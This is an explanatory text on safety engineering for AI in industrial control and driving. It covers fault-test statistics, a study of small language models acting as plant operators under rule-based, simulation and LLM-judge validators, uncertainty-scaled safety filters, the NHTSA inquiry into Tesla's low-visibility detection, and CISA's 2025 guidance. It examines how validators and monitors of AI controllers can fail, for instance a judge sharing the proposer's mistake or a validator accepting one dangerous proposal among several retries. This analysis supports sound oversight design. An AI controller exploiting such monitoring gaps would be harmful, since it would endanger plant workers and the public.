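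Language models add randomness. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all, notes that engineers usually build it in, so the same input can produce different responses. One successful fault test therefore proves little. If a model mishandles a fault with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability

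$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails 1% of the time on a given fault, the chance of seeing no failures drops below 5% only after about 300 tests. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure, for each fault.

### What operators have deployed

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what the model is connected to.

| Role | What the model does | After a wrong reading |
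|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action to a person | The person may notice, if other information is available |
| Set-point change | Gives an ordinary controller a new target | The controller pursues the wrong target, within whatever range the designer allowed |
| Direct control | Commands the valve, heater or brake | The process starts to move at once |

Google's subsidiary DeepMind began by recommending data-centre cooling settings for staff to apply, and in 2018 announced a system that controlled the cooling automatically, choosing new settings every five minutes. Its safeguards would still look sensible today: the software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, the local control system checked the rest against fixed limits, and operators could take over at any moment.

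In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, directly control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The announcements of the trial and the adoption show that learned control can work for long periods, but a month of normal running is little evidence of how a controller would handle a failed sensor unless one fails in that time.

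CISA's guidance is a more recent account of how industry uses AI, though it mixes established uses with potential ones. Near the machinery, some controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. In control rooms, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At levels above the control room, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Language models typically run on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. So at the end of 2025, most of the listed uses were advisory, and language models were not usually part of plant control.

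Road vehicles are probably the largest use of trained models that control actuators directly. Waymo's fleet has about 3,000 driverless taxis, while a US investigation into driver assistance covers 3.2 million Teslas.

### Language models as plant operators

Researchers have begun to test language models on the job of a control room operator during a fault. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into about four tonnes of acetone an hour. It has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The language model sits above all of these:

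1. A statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with patterns from normal operation. It calls for a decision when the pattern has been broken for three samples in a row, taken half a minute apart.
2. A diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and a database of the plant's equipment supplies the relevant connections and limits.
3. The language model proposes up to three commands. It may start a spare pump, change a target within a fixed range, change the production rate or do nothing, among other things. It cannot set a valve directly or alter an interlock.
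4. A validator accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection the model may try again, up to four proposals in all.
5. The ordinary controllers carry out the accepted command, and the interlocks can override it.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five forms of validation, ranging from none to a simulation of the next 30 minutes. They tested each form with four small language models in 20 fault scenarios, for a total of 400 combinations.

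| Arrangement | Scenarios that ended in a plant stop |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with validation | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without validation | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with fixed rule checks | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as judge | 15 |

Without an agent, the faults cost $399,000 under the study's assumed prices. With validation, the three stronger models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that. Four scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling that no single permitted command could fix, so better reasoning alone might not have been enough.

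The judge clearly didn't help, whereas the fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops. The difference between 13 and 15 stops is too small to show that judging made things worse. The judge was a second call to the same model that had made the proposal, so the two could share a mistake, as two identical sensors can. A judge can also do harm by rejecting a good proposal, because the plant then gets no help.

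Wan and colleagues' warning about repeated tries also applies here, because a validator that tests four proposals one at a time has four chances to accept a dangerous one.

#### A pressure sensor that reads too low

Only one of the ten faults in these scenarios is a sensor fault. The transmitter on the reactor reads 1.2 bar too low. At the normal pressure of 3.0 bar it shows 1.8 bar, so the controller closes the hydrogen vent to bring the pressure back up. The reading would return to its target only at a true pressure of

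$$3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2\ \text{bar}$$

One interlock stops the heating and opens the vent at 4.0 bar, and another stops the plant at 4.35 bar.

The correct response is to lower the pressure target, even though the displayed pressure is already too low. The agent's authority limit allows a target as low as 2.5 bar, which would hold the true pressure at 3.7 bar, below both interlocks. The limit also allows a target as high as 3.4 bar. If the agent trusted the reading and chose that target, the true pressure would rise toward 4.6 bar, and only the interlocks could stop it.

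The experiment is easier for the agent than a real plant would be. The simulated interlocks use the true pressure, so a sensor fault can never disable them. Real interlocks need their own sensors, which can fail together with the main ones, as happened with the backup regulators in Merrimack Valley. The 30-minute simulation also starts from the plant's true state. In a real plant, a simulation that took its starting pressure from the faulty transmitter would begin 1.2 bar too low and might let the wrong command through.

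The fixed rules have a similar weakness. They require the agent to support each command with entries from a record of trusted evidence, which includes the current measurements. They also rightly require a check that the measurement behind a set-point change has been verified, but someone still has to supply an independent way to verify it.

The simulation pauses while the model decides, which sets $t_{\text{decide}}$ to zero in the time inequality. If each proposal and its review took 30 seconds, four attempts would take two minutes, which is short enough for a slowly filling tank but may be too long for a runaway reaction. The reported totals also combine pump, valve, process and sensor faults, so they show that agents can help keep a plant running but give little evidence of how well agents recognise a false reading.

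Related work leaves much the same gap. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) went further towards direct control. It describes a test in which language models set the power of two small heaters under uneven faults, with a conventional controller for comparison, and calls the work preliminary. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) lists hardware tests under sensor noise as a remaining task. One research question in *From Detection to Action* (2026) is whether corrective actions arrive within a reasonable time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists delay and integration with safety systems among the constraints on deployment.

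### Safety margins that grow with uncertainty

If a model's output came with a measure of its reliability, a designer could make the controller more cautious when reliability was low. One common method is to train an ensemble of several networks, for example five, on the same data from different random starting points. The networks give similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers tend to scatter on unfamiliar ones, so the variance serves as an uncertainty score. Another method, SCOD, takes less computation and needs only one network. It stores a compressed description of how sensitive the network's fit is around its training data and gives a high score when a new input doesn't match that description.

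Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, connect such a score to a control barrier function, the filter that limited the underwater robot's speed near a wall. That filter assumed a fixed maximum error $\varepsilon$. Theirs calculates a new one for every measurement $y$. For a single quantity, such as distance, the method works as follows:

1. Collect measurements for which the true distance is known, and compute the uncertainty score $U$ for each.
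2. Discard those with unusual scores.
3. Divide each remaining error by its score. The largest result is the ratio $\varphi$.
4. In operation, multiply the current score by this ratio to get the assumed error:

$$\varepsilon(y) = \varphi\,U(y)$$

When the score doubles, the safety margin doubles too, without anyone having to identify what is unusual about the input.

Yun and Azizan tested the filter on a simulated model car that had to drive around an obstacle. They had trained its network on small round obstacles, then gave it much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

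| Filter and obstacle | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, familiar obstacle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard filter, unfamiliar obstacle | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive filter with SCOD, unfamiliar obstacle | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive filter with ensemble, unfamiliar obstacle | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot faced an unfamiliar obstacle in fog-like conditions. It collided in 97 of 100 trials with the standard filter and in none with either adaptive filter. However, the robot had no destination, so a filter that kept it still would have scored just as well.

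These are large improvements, and the car's filter did more than stop the vehicle. But no collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, even for the same kind of obstacle. The better of the two car filters also used error estimates that were usually too small, so the true distance fell within the estimated range only about 21% of the time. Yun and Azizan write that high coverage was not their aim, but the car's success cannot have depended on a reliable bound on the distance error. This makes it hard to predict how well the filter would work elsewhere.

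#### When the score is wrong

An uncertainty score is well calibrated if large errors come with correspondingly high scores. Suppose the underwater robot now estimates its distance from the wall with a camera and a trained network, and calibration gives $\varphi$ = 0.3 m. In murky water the network estimates 1.5 m when the wall is only 0.5 m away. With $\kappa$ still at 0.1 per second, the speed limit is

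$$v \le 0.1\,(\hat{d} - 0.3\,U)$$

If the score rises to 4, the margin is 1.2 m. The robot may move at 3 cm a second, and if the error stays at 1 m, the filter stops it 0.2 m from the wall. If the score stays at 1, the margin is 0.3 m and the robot may move at 12 cm a second. At the moment it touches the wall, the network still estimates 1 m and the filter still allows 7 cm a second. To prevent the collision, the score would have to be at least

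$$U \ge \frac{|\hat{d} - d|}{\varphi} = \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

The networks in an ensemble share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake and agree on a bad estimate, which then gets a low score.

ATOM-CBF's calibration also has to deal with this problem. Its second step discards measurements with unusual scores, partly because some combine a very low score with a noticeable error. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all of the measurements, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of cars that reached the goal dropped from 96.1% to 28.3%. But a low score with a noticeable error is the combination that defeats the filter, so discarding those measurements also discards some of the best evidence of how often it occurs.

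A faulty sensor can produce a familiar input. If the example tank's gauge sticks at 3 m, the model receives a value that appeared thousands of times in its training data. All five networks agree, the score stays low and the pump keeps running. A model that also receives the pump's state and the last hour of readings is more likely to catch the fault, because a flat level with the pump running should be rare in its training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs helps with fog, strange obstacles and new operating conditions, but designers still need older checks, such as a second sensor of another type, to catch wrong readings that look plausible.

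### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. It relies on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can impair their view. A separate function, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver.

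NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in such conditions. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). The analysis will assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA 2026, opening summary).

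In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed so far, according to passages quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The count is now nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA is examining six more for a possible connection, according to a Reuters report relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

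Nine crashes among three million vehicles is not enough information to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how often the cars drove through glare or fog with the system on. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

Tesla generally maintains that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. It also updated the detection system after the pedestrian's death, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. That can be true in clear weather, but radar would also provide a check, because a disagreement between it and the cameras would be a sign that one of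 them was impaired.

An alert immediately before the crash leaves the driver less than the 2.72 seconds an average takeover takes, so a late alert is still harmful even though the driver is responsible.

A car that recognised its reduced range of vision could respond without waiting for the driver, by slowing down until it could stop within the distance it can see. For a visible distance $D$, a delay $t_d$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, the highest safe speed is

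$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t_d^2 + \frac{2D}{a}} - t_d\right)$$

If the cameras can see 60 m and the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, the car can stop within that distance from up to 24 m/s when it brakes by itself after half a second, but only from about 15 m/s when it depends on an average driver. At 20 m/s, it can therefore stop in time by itself, but not if it waits for the driver to take over. This protection works only if the car estimates $D$ correctly, and the investigation casts doubt on its ability to do so.

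On 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla a formal request for more information. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article citing the car website Electrek, reports that the 24 requests cover an internal Tesla document named "Radar Saves Us" and that Tesla had until 12 August to respond. The requests reportedly also cover a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that account is accurate, the change deserves attention, because the driving experiments found that people took over faster when they could hear or feel the request.

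An engineering analysis is often the last stage before a recall, though NHTSA can also close the case. Digital Trends still described the investigation as an engineering analysis in an article about a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or established that poor visibility played any part.

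### The December 2025 guidance for industrial operators

CISA and its partners wrote their voluntary guidance for the owners of plants and other critical infrastructure. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They also advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. A float switch would do the job for the example tank. It stops the pump more dependably than any trained model, and a technician can test it in a minute.

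The rest varies in how directly a designer can use it.

| Recommendation | What a designer can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | Give the model no access to trip values, bypasses or shutdown logic | A set-point change can also be dangerous, as with the biased pressure sensor |
| Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop | Require approval for each command, and time the whole response | Useless where the process is faster than the person |
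| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Write down the limits and practise the switch | The guidance gives no values, and the fallback may use the same bad sensor |
| Check AI output against alternative sensors | Name a second instrument, or a direct inspection, for each important output | Somebody has to pay for the instrument and maintain it |
| Send data out of the plant without giving the AI access to it | Use a one-way connection | Suits advice, and rules out automatic control |
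| Test outside the live plant first, then with real hardware | Add stuck, drifting and delayed readings to the tests | The guidance doesn't specify sensor faults |
| Make vendors disclose AI features and let the operator disable them | Put both in the contract and try the off switch | The plant must still be able to run without them |

The one-way connection is the easiest of these to verify, because a reviewer can inspect it without understanding the model. The guidance gives the example of a model that reads data from a generator through such a connection and predicts failures 30 days ahead. If a vibration sensor drifts, the worst likely results are a part replaced too early or a breakdown that the existing protection has to handle anyway.

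Human oversight is harder to put into practice. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests requiring a person to intervene when a safety threshold or another sensor triggers it. This is better than asking someone to watch a screen, because the trigger doesn't depend on the model's output. A designer should still apply the five conditions for counting a person as protection. An approval button fails the second condition if the person pressing it relies on the same wrong reading.

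CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems, that AI may not meet the safety certification that plants require, and that it is still unclear whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. A designer therefore can't yet rely on a certificate or an explanation, and has to contain the damage from outside the model, with fixed limits on what it can command and an independent shutdown.

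The guidance advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, because a model becomes less accurate as the process changes. But a model retrained on data from a drifting sensor can learn to treat wrong readings as normal, and each retraining can change how it responds to a fault. The guidance also calls for validation in a simulated environment before deployment. For a model that affects control, that should mean repeating the complete set of sensor-fault tests for every new version. A plant that cannot do this should retrain less often or use the model only for advice.
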